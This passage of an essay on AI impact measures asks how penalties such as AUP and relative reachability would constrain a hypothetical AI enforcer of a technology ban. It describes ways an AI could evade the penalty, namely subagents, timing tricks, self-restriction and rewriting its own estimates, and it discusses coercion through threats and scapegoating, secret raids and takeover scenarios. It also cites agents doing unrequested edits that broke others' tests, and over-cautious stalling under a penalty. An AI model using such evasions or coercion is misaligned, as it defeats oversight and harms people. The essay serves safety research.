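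The simplest version exempts one message from the penalty. The AI may send a single output, and the penalty compares only worlds in which that output appears. A backup device emits random messages when the AI is off, so the same output can appear without the AI. The AI then gains nothing by influencing the world through any other route, but the message can contain anything, and Armstrong and Levinstein label this channel unsafe. An enforcer could use it to tell human inspectors where a hidden lab is. Over 5,000 messages, though, an AI that can write anything to people with police powers has most of the influence the penalty was meant to prevent.

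A second version exempts a result that people confirm with an announcement. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if they multiply their fortune by ten within a year. The penalty then compares the world where the AI helped and the owners made the announcement with one where the AI was off and they made it anyway, through luck. If the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, a random choice would have picked the winner one time in a thousand. The AI can therefore make a lucky outcome likely without penalty, but it is still penalised for doing more than luck could have done.

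This fits enforcement surprisingly well. If the announcement is "nobody broke the rule this year", the comparison is with a year in which the ban happened to hold without the enforcer. In that year the forbidden AI doesn't exist, everyone is alive and the hospital is open, so the penalty includes the full impact of closing the hospital. None of the inaction baselines did this when inaction would have led to a catastrophe.

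But the construction works only if the lucky outcome is reasonably likely. If each of 5,000 attempts at a breach had a 99 per cent chance of failing on its own, the chance that all of them failed would be less than one in a billion trillion. In the few possible worlds where a ban held for twenty years without an enforcer, the likeliest explanation may be a war that destroyed the chip industry or a dictatorship that forbade computers. An enforcer with a low impact compared with those worlds could do terrible things. The designer could instead condition on the ban holding for one week, and start a new enforcer each week, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs can have a large impact together. They propose making each AI indifferent to the others, but admit that this solves only one problem and doesn't guarantee that there are no others.

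They also describe splitting an act between two AIs. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and Alice and Bob each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact, and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and the laser hits. Neither AI can include anything dangerous in its coordinate, because that would have an impact even if the other were off.

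Two AIs could locate a secret weapons lab like this, one giving its latitude and the other its longitude. They could probably do it only once, because an enforcer has to watch the world, and after the first raid each AI would know that the other had been on. According to Armstrong and Levinstein, AIs that observe each other while assuming the other is off would have to invent complicated explanations for what they saw, and their behaviour is likely to become undefined.

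They suggest that an AI that must move around and notice things first work out general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", while assuming that the other AI is off. It would then apply those concepts in the real world, where the other AI is on. This is the only one of the four constructions that suits an enforcer that works for years, and it is the least finished. The AI could settle on the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which also counts as low impact when the other AI is assumed to be off. People can immediately see that this concept is artificial, but nobody had an easy rule for excluding all such concepts.

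### Exempting what follows from success

The causal graph that Lindner and colleagues proposed for the baseline could also define the exemption. The enforcer would have to leave the effects of its success alone, and the penalty would still apply to its other effects.

In the lab-and-hospital case, this gives the right answer without any information about what hospitals are for. Cutting the district's line causes both the breach to fail and the hospital to close, but the failed breach doesn't cause the closure, so the closure is a side effect. The answer depends on how the designer words the goal. If the goal is "the district has no power" instead of "the device doesn't get finished", the closure follows from achieving the goal, and the exemption covers it. An answer in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* lists the difficulty of separating side effects from effects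 that are merely causally downstream as a reason to doubt the whole approach.

A long ban makes the separation much harder. Suppose the enforcer shuts down a research team in March, and the team moves abroad and tries again in June. The second attempt is a consequence of the shutdown's success, so an enforcer that must leave such consequences alone couldn't stop it. If the ban prevented the end of the world, everything anyone does afterwards is a consequence of its success. The designer would have to trace each later effect along separate paths, some through the prevented breach and others through the enforcer's methods. For open-ended tasks like this one, Lindner and colleagues only name a possible tool, causal influence diagrams, which add an agent's decisions and rewards to a causal graph.

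### Whether low-impact agents are fit for this work

Some alignment researchers think that changing the penalty's weight or adding exemptions would not resolve the underlying difficulty. They expect people to want advanced AI's help through a dangerous period of rapid change, including help enforcing agreements on risky technology. They ask in what sense the outcomes they fear would involve more impact than the help they want. Low impact makes sense to them in one situation, where people could transform the world with AI, have all decided not to, and mainly worry about doing it by accident. They consider that situation unlikely.

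Defenders reply that limiting each agent would slow the whole process down. No single agent could change the world much or gain power by surprise, and if impact were measured well, the combined impact of many agents would not exceed the sum of their individual limits. Low-impact AIs might also answer technical questions, including how to align stronger systems, although acting on the answers would not be low impact.

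The reply works better for advisers than for enforcers. An enforcer has to make some of the large changes that an adviser can leave to the people it advises, and 5,000 allowances add up to a large total. But a rule enforcer would be built in a situation close to the one the critics find unlikely, since its builders have decided to hold a technology back and want as little else as possible to change. The objection therefore seems weaker against a rule enforcer than against a general assistant, provided that the measure distinguishes enforcement from a takeover.

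Another answer in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* holds that AUP aims only to avoid catastrophic side effects. An agent whose safety depends on AUP is therefore fit only for work that reduces existential risk, where lesser damage may be worth accepting. Enforcing a ban on a world-ending technology is work of that kind. The hospital would then fall outside what the measure is supposed to protect. Rohin Shah, quoted in the same discussion, expects a strong trade-off in any case. He thinks a measure that doesn't depend on human values and prevents every catastrophe would probably leave the AI unable to do much that is useful.

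*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measured such a trade-off in current AI agents by having two language-model agents work in a shared code repository. Each agent owned some files, and an agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer stopped responding, the owners often made the change as a favour, without being told to help. In the relevant test, the obvious way to do each favour broke software belonging to an absent third team, while a more careful way broke nothing. One agent, for instance, raised a size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service in the repository, when it could have added a separate limit for the one service that needed it.

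The researchers then added a penalty under which both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. Over 20 runs of ten tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. Favours fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent of tasks. Harmful favours therefore halved, from 34 to 17 per cent of all tasks, while harmless ones rose from about 43 to 54 per cent. The penalty also stopped some good work. In one case, an agent had earlier made a harmless change to how long a service kept its logs. With the penalty, it said only that it had no objection and left the request with the silent reviewer.

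So a side-effect penalty can remove half of the damage while allowing most of the useful work. But Choudhury and colleagues wrote the definition of harm into the scoring rule. The absent teams' tests specified what those teams needed, and the agents knew that breaking a test would lose them points. Before each task, the agents also received a record of the penalties so far. When the researchers dropped the penalty and instead told the agents which edit had broken which test, the share of favours that did harm fell further, to 20.7 per cent, and the agents did more favours than before.

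## How people react to the enforcer, and who is charged for it

Most of a rule enforcer's effects come through other people's reactions. When it closes a smuggler's warehouse, the smuggler looks for another one, a rival gives up the trade, the neighbours protest, and an honest chip dealer moves abroad to escape inspections. None of this would have happened without the enforcer, but each reaction is somebody's own decision. The designer of an impact measure has to decide whether to penalize the enforcer for these reactions.

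### Clinginess and scapegoating

Turner analysed this choice in 2018, using the example of a small forest fire in California. An agent could light the fire itself, persuade someone to light it, provoke someone into lighting it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. For an agent that foresees every consequence, these cases are alike, because the fire happens only if the agent acts. If the agent is penalised for every such effect, it has a reason to control other people, since whatever they do in response adds to its penalty. Turner calls such an agent clingy. Clinginess resembles the interference in the Sushi world, but extends to people's reactions to the agent.

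To find a fairer charge, Turner imagined a game between a machine, M, and a human, H, who can stand for everyone else. The analysis assumes that M predicts H and the consequences of every action perfectly, that it makes sense to ask what H would have done in other circumstances, and that the designer can identify all the relevant agents. Turner thought identifying them reliably would be hard, but saw no alternative. For an enforcer, a company might count as one agent or as ten thousand employees, and perhaps the AI systems that place its orders count too. The enforcer would be charged for the behaviour of anyone missing from the list, as if they were part of the environment.

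Let E be the set of effects that follow from H's plan and M's plan together, and let ∅ mean that M does nothing. If M acts only once, it pays for

$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) - E(\pi_H, \varnothing)$$

This is the familiar comparison with inaction. Over many turns, however, H sees what M does and may change course, and M shouldn't have to pay for that. Turner therefore has H behave in both worlds as if M had carried out its plan:

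$$E(\pi_{H|M}, \pi_M) - E(\pi_{H|M}, \varnothing)$$

H's reaction now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the enforcer closes a warehouse and the neighbours march on the town hall, they also march in the comparison world, so the march adds nothing to the enforcer's penalty.

This fails when M's action is what makes the reaction possible. Suppose M pushes a vase to within H's reach and H decides to break it. In the comparison world the vase never moved, so H can't break it, and M is penalized for H's decision. Turner's solution goes through M's plan one step at a time and compares stopping just before each step with stopping just after it. But if M pushes a vase off a table and catches it, stopping after the push would let the vase fall, so M would be penalized for a breakage that never happens. To avoid this, the penalty covers only effects that also occur when M completes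 the plan.

The result removes clinginess, but if M isn't penalized for what H does, it can make H do its work through threats or more direct coercion. Turner calls this scapegoating. An enforcer could order a militia to burn down a district that hides a laboratory, threaten the militia with something worse if it refuses, and receive no penalty for the fire. Turner concluded that impact measures lie on a scale between holding the agent responsible for everything, so that it gains by taking away people's freedom, and requiring the designer to assume that nobody can corrupt people.

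### Restrictions imposed beforehand

Krakovna wasn't sure that an agent penalized for people's reactions would try to freeze everyone in place, since that is itself a very large effect. It might avoid putting pressure on people instead. She also said that the stepwise inaction baseline removes one form of clinginess. Once the enforcer has closed the warehouse, the neighbours' anger is part of the next baseline, so breaking up their march would not reduce its penalty. The enforcer is penalized for the march once, when it closes the warehouse, because the inaction rollout from that point includes the march. It therefore has a reason to close the warehouse in a way that upsets fewer people. Krakovna thought this was desirable, and pointed out that the same property discourages scapegoating.

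Turner agreed that a reasonable person would respond well to this incentive, but objected that an agent could also reduce the predicted reaction by restricting people beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each raid leads to protests with an impact of 2, and that a permanent curfew would prevent them all but has an impact of 50. For a single raid, the curfew has more impact than the protests. Ignoring its upkeep, the two are equal at 25 raids, and enforcing a ban for twenty years might take 5,000. An enforcer penalized for people's reactions also has a reason to keep its raids secret, because people don't protest against a raid they never hear about.

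Turner's proposed safeguard, intent verification, gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't advance the agent's task compared with doing nothing. This would stop a paperclip robot from imposing a curfew, which makes no paperclips, but not an enforcer, because people confined to their homes break fewer rules.

### A threat that nobody tests

Deterrence depends entirely on how people react. Suppose the enforcer announces that it will destroy any laboratory that does forbidden research. Nobody disobeys, but 400 laboratories close as a precaution because their lawful work looks similar. In the inaction rollout, the enforcer makes the announcement and then does nothing more. After some months somebody breaks the rule and goes unpunished, and the 400 laboratories reopen within a year. The penalty therefore covers at most 400 laboratory-years of lost work. In reality, the enforcer keeps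 sending out patrols and the laboratories stay closed for twenty years, a loss of 8,000 laboratory-years.

Each patrol could add to the penalty, because the laboratories might reopen a day sooner if the agent skipped it. If every comparison ran to the same distant date, these small penalties would add up to at least the whole effect. But an agent that looks only nine days ahead would predict that the laboratories stay closed whether or not it patrols today, so their closure would add nothing to the patrol's penalty. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for effects that are years away. The threat can therefore end a whole field of lawful research while adding almost nothing to the penalty at any step.

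AUP misses the effect for another reason. An enforcer able to carry out a threat can make it next week instead of today, so the most it could attain for any auxiliary goal already includes whatever it could get by threatening people. Making the threat therefore changes this amount very little.

When a commenter asked whether an AUP agent might extort people, Turner thought it unlikely. A threat that gives the agent more power incurs a penalty, and because the rollout assumes that the agent stops acting after the threat, people have a chance to respond. Neither point is very reassuring about an enforcer, because it already has the power and everybody expects it to keep acting.

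### A world where nobody switched it on

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on, and comparing against it captures the full effect of a threat. If nobody had switched the enforcer on, the 400 laboratories would be open, so all 8,000 laboratory-years count. To give that world some probability, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Later researchers, including Krakovna and colleagues, mostly replaced this baseline with one in which the AI is on but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. People who know that an enforcer is watching behave differently even if it never acts.

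The intended effect also counts. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is how many randomly chosen facts about the world some decades later, perhaps fifty years, an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had run. They compare a low-impact AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace. An enforcer that has kept a major technology out of the world for fifty years would leave traces everywhere. Every successful enforcer therefore has a high impact on this measure, even if it has never used force. Armstrong and Levinstein would also keep the AI in a box, so that people couldn't see it was active and its existence alone would change nothing. That rules out deterrence, which requires people to know about the enforcer.

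It is also hard to say what people would do if the AI failed to start. *humans get different counterfactuals*, a post that Armstrong and Levinstein cite, suggests that they might panic because something so improbable had happened, or switch the AI on again. The post proposes adding an earlier stage that blocks the signal one time in a hundred. People can't tell which stage failed, so they assume it was the more likely one. A one per cent chance is also high enough for them to plan ahead and agree not to try again immediately.

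This could make the baseline much more suitable for an enforcer. Governments that expected a one per cent chance of failure would probably prepare human inspectors as a fallback, so the enforcer's impact would be measured against ordinary policing instead of lawlessness. However, according to the post, the method can't be used if the AI's failure to start would be extremely dangerous. When the ban covers a device that could kill everyone, a real one per cent chance of having no enforcer may be too high.

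### Which reactions a police power should answer for

People hold a police force responsible for some of the reactions it causes but not others, so a rule that treats all reactions the same way will be wrong in some cases.

| Reaction | If the enforcer pays for it | If it doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler gives up the trade | It has a reason to deter less | It can deter smugglers freely |
| An honest laboratory closes out of caution | It has a reason to make the rule clearer | It has no reason to reassure anyone |
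| Neighbours march in protest | It gains by preventing marches | It has no reason to stop the march |
| A frightened official burns down a district for it | It has a reason not to use such officials | It can rule through them |

Most people would want the enforcer to be penalized over the honest laboratory and the frightened official, but not over the smuggler or the march. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let the designer give individuals or groups different weights. The enforcer could then be penalized for the honest laboratory's losses and not for the smuggler's, but someone would first have to decide who is honest and who is a smuggler.

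For single acts, the stepwise baseline seems to suit a police power best. It makes the enforcer consider how people will react to a raid, but gives it no reason to suppress them once the raid is over. The designer would still need separate rules against curfews and secrecy. A penalty based on comparison with a world that never had an enforcer is much worse, because the enforcer could reduce the penalty most easily by letting the ban fail. But that comparison gives the information a legislature would need to decide whether to renew the ban, including the 8,000 lost laboratory-years.

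Krakovna wondered whether some combination of stepwise inaction and inaction since the start could avoid the trade-off. The safest combination is probably to penalize the enforcer step by step and report the comparison with inaction since the start to people. They would then have to judge whether the ban was worth the loss.

### Telling influence from coercion

Turner doubted that a formula could sort such reactions without value judgements. An AI might force someone at gunpoint to break a vase, or it might do something else and the person might then break a vase for their own reasons. Turner knew of no way to distinguish these cases without relying on human values, but had a hunch that if a formula existed, it might use something like the Shapley value.

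The Shapley value divides a joint result among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the change they make by joining the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. The Shapley value is the only method under which the shares add up to the total, nobody's share depends on their name, and anyone who contributes more to the blame of every group gets a larger share.

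The Shapley value doesn't answer Turner's question when it is applied directly to effects. If the AI orders a person at gunpoint to break the vase, the vase breaks only if the AI makes the threat and the person obeys, so each gets half the blame. If the AI merely moves the vase within reach of someone who then chooses to break it, both are still necessary and each gets half. An enforcer could also reduce its share by involving more people. If burning down a district requires its threat and the help of each of 99 frightened officials, its share is one hundredth.

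*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the effect of an action into a part that passes through agents' later choices and a part that passes through the rest of the world. In one of its simulations, a clinician and an AI treat a patient for sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at one particular step, there is an 82 per cent chance that the treatment would have succeeded. The method attributes 45.6 per cent of the effect of overruling the AI to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition.

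With a split like this, a designer could penalize the enforcer at the full rate for its direct effects and at half the rate for people's reactions, a design that would fall in the middle of Turner's scale. But Triantafyllou and colleagues take the list of agents as given, and their method treats a choice made in terror like any other choice.

Researchers have tried to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) found no widely agreed theory of manipulation. Defining it as trickery leaves out emotional blackmail, while a broader definition includes any story with a plot twist. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An enforcer's public threat involves an incentive and probably intent but isn't covert, and whether it harms people depends on what they value.

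Newer definitions of manipulation differ on whether threats count. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards a hidden objective, which excludes a threat made openly for a stated purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a language model to look for cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. This model found such cues in 30.3 per cent of responses when the researchers explicitly steered the tested model towards manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they didn't. Every deterrent appeals to fear, so a test based on these cues would probably flag both a fair warning and a protection racket.

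*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives formal support to Turner's doubt. In its example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first values exposure at −100, but once converted he values each further exposure at +100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's opinion at the time, it will convert him. With a different story, the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable, so the mathematics alone may not settle which influence is acceptable.

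Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either let the AI influence people in undesirable ways or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many settings. An enforcer faces the same difficulty when it teaches people about its rule. It could explain to students why the banned research is dangerous or frighten them away from the whole subject, and the same number might choose another career either way.

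## What a superintelligent agent does to the measure

An agent in a grid world can only move, push and wait, so it is unlikely to find a weakness in the formula that penalises it. A superintelligent enforcer could think of plans that no designer had considered, including ones that earn the full reward while keeping the penalty close to zero. In 2020, Turner tried to redesign AUP to withstand such an agent.

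### Catastrophe and power

The redesign depends on the conjecture that wrong goals tend to lead an AI to cause catastrophe because the best way to pursue them is to take power from people. Turner argues that people can recover from most losses as long as they control their future, and that an AI seldom has a reason to harm them badly except to get resources or stop them from interfering. If so, an agent that gains no power won't cause a catastrophe, whatever people value, and a penalty on gaining power could be value-agnostic.

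Turner's thesis gives the conjecture some mathematical support by proving that, in a range of simple models, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. But Turner put the conjecture's probability at only 70 per cent in 2020, and accepted that there are exceptions, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war. Krakovna was more doubtful, because people already worry about pandemics and accidental wars, and a superintelligence could easily trigger one without taking over the world.

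Turner wrote that AUP probably wouldn't allow an AI to keep the world safe single-handedly, because stopping dangerous AIs early takes power, and the penalty restricts well-meaning agents as much as bad ones. Turner also thinks the idea of a low-impact singleton, meaning a single agent that controls the world, makes little sense. A rule enforcer needs less control than that, but it still needs more power than anyone who wants to break the rule. Its builders could perhaps give it that power before they switch it on and use the penalty only to stop it from gaining more.

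### From survival to the agent's own goal

Turner began with a version of AUP whose only auxiliary goal is survival, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. An agent's ability to survive is a fairly good stand-in for its power, since money, copies of itself and control over its operators would all help it stay on. Turner thought that if the comparison also covered a week of waiting after each action, the penalty would catch all the classic takeover scenarios.

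A superintelligent agent might gain power without raising its measured ability to survive. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour. If the agent ever starts to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine limits it to the survival prospects it had before. The agent never does so, and the machine never restricts it. The agent can therefore gain as much power as it likes while its measured ability to survive stays the same.

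Turner's remedy was to drop the separate goal and use the agent's own task. An agent wants power so that it can do better at its task, so the new penalty applies to any gain in its ability to do that task. The agent can no longer raise one quantity while holding the other still, because they are the same quantity. After some further changes, the penalty became

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\; 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s, \varnothing)}$$

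Here V is the most task reward the agent could collect starting from a given state, s is the present state, and the other two states follow from taking action a and from doing nothing. Q is the most task reward the agent could collect if it did nothing for one step and then acted optimally.

The top line leaves out the agent's reward at the present step, so the agent can collect that reward without penalty as long as its prospects don't improve. Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if taking immediate reward is safe. The top line also leaves out losses, because Turner wanted the agent to be free to choose mild plans that leave it less able to do its task.

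The penalty's denominator is the value the agent expects to lose by idling for one step. Turner noticed that even a superintelligence locked in a box could expect to get nearly everything it wants eventually, so hardly any action changes its expected value by much. Dividing by its total expected value, as ordinary AUP does, would make the penalty almost vanish. Dividing by the loss from one idle step instead gives the agent's best action a penalty of about λ, however small the differences in value are. If doing nothing is already the best option, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing.

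Turner tried the formula in Correction, the grid world with the off-switch. Ordinary AUP without rollouts had disabled the switch at any penalty weight up to 1. With the new formula, the agent disabled it only at weights up to 0.125. The agent also lost points for following the best route to its goal before reaching it, whereas it had previously lost them mainly for finishing the run. This is an improvement, but in a world with one switch, and Turner left open whether the formula would produce mild plans in richer worlds.

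### The price of stopping the device

In the lab-and-hospital case, suppose the enforcer's goal is "no device", with a reward of 1 for each day without one and a discount factor of 0.996. A future without the device is worth 250, and a future with it is worth 0. Cutting the lab's line, cutting the district's line and taking remote control all secure the 250, so the formula's numerator is 250. Today's reward is the same whatever the enforcer does, so the denominator is 0.996 × 250, or 249. The penalty for each act is therefore about 1.004λ.

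This calculation doesn't include the hospital or the enforcer's new control over the district. The formula penalises success, so the three acts, which succeed equally, receive the same penalty.

The acts could also differ in how reliably they work. Keep the earlier probabilities of 0.98 for the lab's line and 0.995 for the district's, and suppose that remote control always works. For an act that works with probability p, the expected reward rises by 249p and the penalty is 1.004pλ, so the enforcer's net gain is

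$$p\,(249 - 1.004\,\lambda)$$

If λ is below about 248, the bracket is positive and the enforcer picks the act with the highest p, which is remote control; above that, it lets the lab finish the device. No weight makes it cut only the lab's line. Krakovna had raised a general worry about the formula, credited to Rohin Shah, that depending on the weight, such an agent seems likely either to do nothing or to maximise its reward as if there were no penalty. Gradually lowering the weight doesn't help, since the takeover and the narrow cut score almost the same.

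Gains in ability also become hard to define over a long ban. Turner's intuition came from the example of a factory owner who tells the manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without expanding capacity. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to a better steel supplier. The same question arises when an enforcer replaces a broken camera or arrests the most talented smuggler, because either action makes next month's enforcement easier.

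### Krakovna's objection

Krakovna mainly objected that the new variant had abandoned AUP's original purpose. Random auxiliary goals might happen to cover what people care about, but the agent's own goal almost certainly doesn't, and if it did, nobody would need an impact measure. She expected the variant to do badly in SafeLife, where an agent can destroy every green pattern without seeking power.

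Krakovna gave the example of an AI that earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and kills most life on Earth, the AI is no better at designing viruses than before, so the formula adds no penalty. But the formula would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks. The example is worrying because it is close to the work of an enforcer that raids weapons laboratories.

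Turner agreed that the variant was wildly inappropriate for worlds like SafeLife, but had been working on a different problem. Designers can't stop a superintelligence from both seeking power and breaking vases unless they can stop it from seeking power, so Turner had started there. A sufficiently intelligent AI would also realise that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would avoid it as long as people kept power over the AI.

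That reply may be reasonable for an assistant. For an enforcer, it holds only if people notice the damage and can punish or replace the system that polices them. It also means that the formula no longer protects the hospital. The enforcer would spare the hospital only because it expected people to object, which requires some knowledge of what people object to. Turner conceded in the same exchange that the equations didn't work as well as hoped, but still suspected that a better version of the idea existed.

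### Subagents

Stuart Armstrong found a more general way around AUP, which scores only what the agent itself could attain. The enforcer can build a subagent, a second agent that acts for it. The subagent carries out the task and also restrains the enforcer, so that the enforcer can never attain much more than if it had done nothing. The enforcer's penalty then stays near zero, and AUP doesn't penalize the subagent.

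In the lab-and-hospital case, taking remote control put all eight outcomes within the enforcer's reach and scored 0.089 under AUP. Suppose the enforcer instead gives the controls to a subagent. Unless the enforcer asks for something else, the subagent stops the device and keeps the hospital open. If the enforcer does ask, the subagent grants only the four outcomes that the enforcer could have reached after doing nothing. The enforcer can then reach five outcomes, and the score falls to 5/6 − 4/5, or 0.033. The score would be the same if the subagent controlled a whole continent, because the enforcer could still reach only five outcomes.

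Turner hoped that own-goal AUP would rule this out, because a subagent that holds the agent back at its own task would seem to defeat the purpose of building one. Armstrong answered with a timing trick that another commenter, Ofer, had first pointed out. Suppose the subagent takes ten days to build. If the enforcer finishes on time, the subagent wastes a day restraining it and starts work on day eleven. If the enforcer takes a day off and finishes late, the subagent starts on day eleven without the wasted day. The enforcer's prospects are therefore the same whether it works or rests today, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. Afterwards the enforcer can do nothing forever, without penalty, while the subagent acts freely.

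Armstrong later stated the problem without referring to subagents. The penalty depends on the most the agent could achieve in future, and an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change that maximum. Banning only subagents would leave other kinds of self-restriction open. The ban would also be hard to write for an enforcer, because it works through drones, inspection software and perhaps human officials. One commenter observed that the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people.

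Armstrong compared AUP with other measures, using the inaction baseline. An agent penalised by relative reachability could also build a subagent, but this wouldn't cancel its penalty. Even so, the usual form of relative reachability wouldn't prevent a takeover.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's general statement and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. The problem had remained after all the other repairs, which Turner took as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder than the rest. Two years later, Turner stated in his thesis that it offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. Nobody seems to have solved the problem within AUP since.

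Overman and Bayati partly avoid it, because their penalty depends on overseers' scores. To lower that penalty, a subagent would have to look harmless to the overseers. In one of their tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger coding agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. However, their guarantee on the rate of harm assumes that an agent cautious enough to always fall back on the default action does little harm. This isn't true of an enforcer whose default is to do nothing.

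### When the forecast gets sharper

The measure can also cause problems for an agent that isn't looking for loopholes. Suppose an enforcer sends a drone to photograph a warehouse. A weak forecaster predicts some noise and a little battery use, while a much better one predicts how the disturbed air will shift next month's storms, who will stay indoors because of them, and which couples will therefore never meet. If the measure compares detailed states of the world, it will assign the flight an enormous impact when it uses the better forecast.

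Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent in such a world will either not act at all or have too weak a penalty to prevent harm. A penalty weight low enough to let the drone fly also lets the enforcer cause a hurricane, because both acts change the weather everywhere. They find this most serious when ordinary actions, such as moving about, have large effects. It matters less if only rare actions, such as firing a weapon, have large effects, since the agent can do most jobs without them. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting, but the agent needs foresight to avoid side effects, so limiting its foresight would defeat the purpose.

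Turner thought AUP escapes these butterfly effects because the agent considers only its own abilities. A storm that moves from one county to the next may leave an enforcer as capable as before. This seems to be an advantage over comparing states directly. But if a hurricane would also leave the enforcer's abilities intact, the enforcer would receive only a small penalty for causing one.

Shah found that foresight also causes a problem for the idea behind AUP, which treats impact on an agent as a change in what it expects to attain. In a world without chance, an agent that predicted everything and planned perfectly would never revise its expectations, so by that definition it would never gain power, even as it took over the world. A formula can still penalize the agent by comparing its real plan with a worse one, such as waiting for a step, but the penalty then depends on which worse plan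 the designer picks. Shah still thought random auxiliary goals were a good proxy for power that fails only in very strange circumstances or when an agent is actively trying to defeat it. Shah therefore considered AUP useful, but not safe for a superintelligence.

### Describing the world coarsely

Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed a cure for excessive detail in 2015. The designer describes the world by millions or billions of varied measurements and ignores everything else. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same measurements count as the same world, or fall into the same "cell". The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

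$$\max_{c}\; \big| P(c \mid \text{on}) - P(c \mid \text{off}) \big|$$

Comparing probabilities rather than actual outcomes helps an impact measure handle chaotic effects. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and decides the result. They don't want to count this as high impact, because many other trivial things could have swung the vote. If the AI couldn't have predicted the effect, the probability of Alice winning is about the same with the AI on or off. They note that the AI's limitations make this easier. An AI that could predict the voter's reaction could use the apricots to choose the winner, and the penalty should then count them.

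When there are many measurements, the penalty can also be tiny even if the AI controls a large share of them. Suppose there are thirty, each equally likely to be high or low and independent of the others. Without the AI, each cell has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI seizes control of ten measurements and fixes their values, the probability of each cell that remains possible rises to about one in a million, so the penalty is only about a millionth. It approaches 1 only when the AI controls nearly every measurement. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer formulas could also work. An obvious candidate adds up the differences over all the cells and halves the total, but this gives 0.5 for fixing one measurement and 0.999 for fixing ten, so the penalty hardly grows after the first few.

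Even with a better formula, an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and then set the measurements to any values. Armstrong and Levinstein intended the method to catch an AI before it starts making sweeping changes. A rule enforcer with sensors and robots everywhere may already be past that point when it starts work. The designer also has to leave out measurements tied too closely to the AI's operation, such as its own electricity use. For an enforcer that bans a major technology, the designer might also have to leave out the output of whole industries.

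Lindner and colleagues add that a coarse description doesn't make the world less chaotic, since a drone in Berlin can still affect the weather in Dhaka. An advanced AI might also replace its designers' description with a finer one because finer descriptions predict better.

A related weakness is that the AI calculates its own penalty from its own probability estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein considered what would happen if it rewrote the part of itself that makes those estimates. They were not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions stayed committed. If the designer had carelessly defined the estimates as the output of a certain box, for instance, the AI could alter the box.

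### The cost of the calculation

An enforcer would have to calculate its penalty for the whole world before every act. The exact form of relative reachability compares pairs of states, and the lab-and-hospital case with ten street lamps already has about 67 million pairs. A world described by a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10⁶⁰. Each further fact multiplies the work by four, so a superintelligence's speed wouldn't solve the problem. The enforcer would have to sample states or use some other shortcut, and its designers would then be relying on the shortcut instead of the formula.

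AUP needs far fewer numbers, but each is harder to compute. For each auxiliary goal, the enforcer must work out the most it could achieve if it devoted itself entirely to that goal, which may be as hard as planning a takeover. With thirty goals, it must solve thirty such problems, each both for the act and for doing nothing. Own-goal AUP takes much less computation because it needs little more than the estimate the agent already makes for its task.

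In SafeLife, AUP added little overhead, and the agent could learn how well it could achieve its auxiliary goal by practising. An enforcer can't practise taking over the Earth, so it would have to use simulations or reasoning to estimate how well it would do, and an error in the estimate would make the penalty wrong too. If the enforcer failed to see that controlling a certain network would let it do almost anything, its penalty for seizing that network would be close to zero.

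### What a reward does in training

Turner later added a warning to the posts about AUP for advanced agents because they treat a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, which Turner had come to consider a serious misconception. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no inclination to press it.

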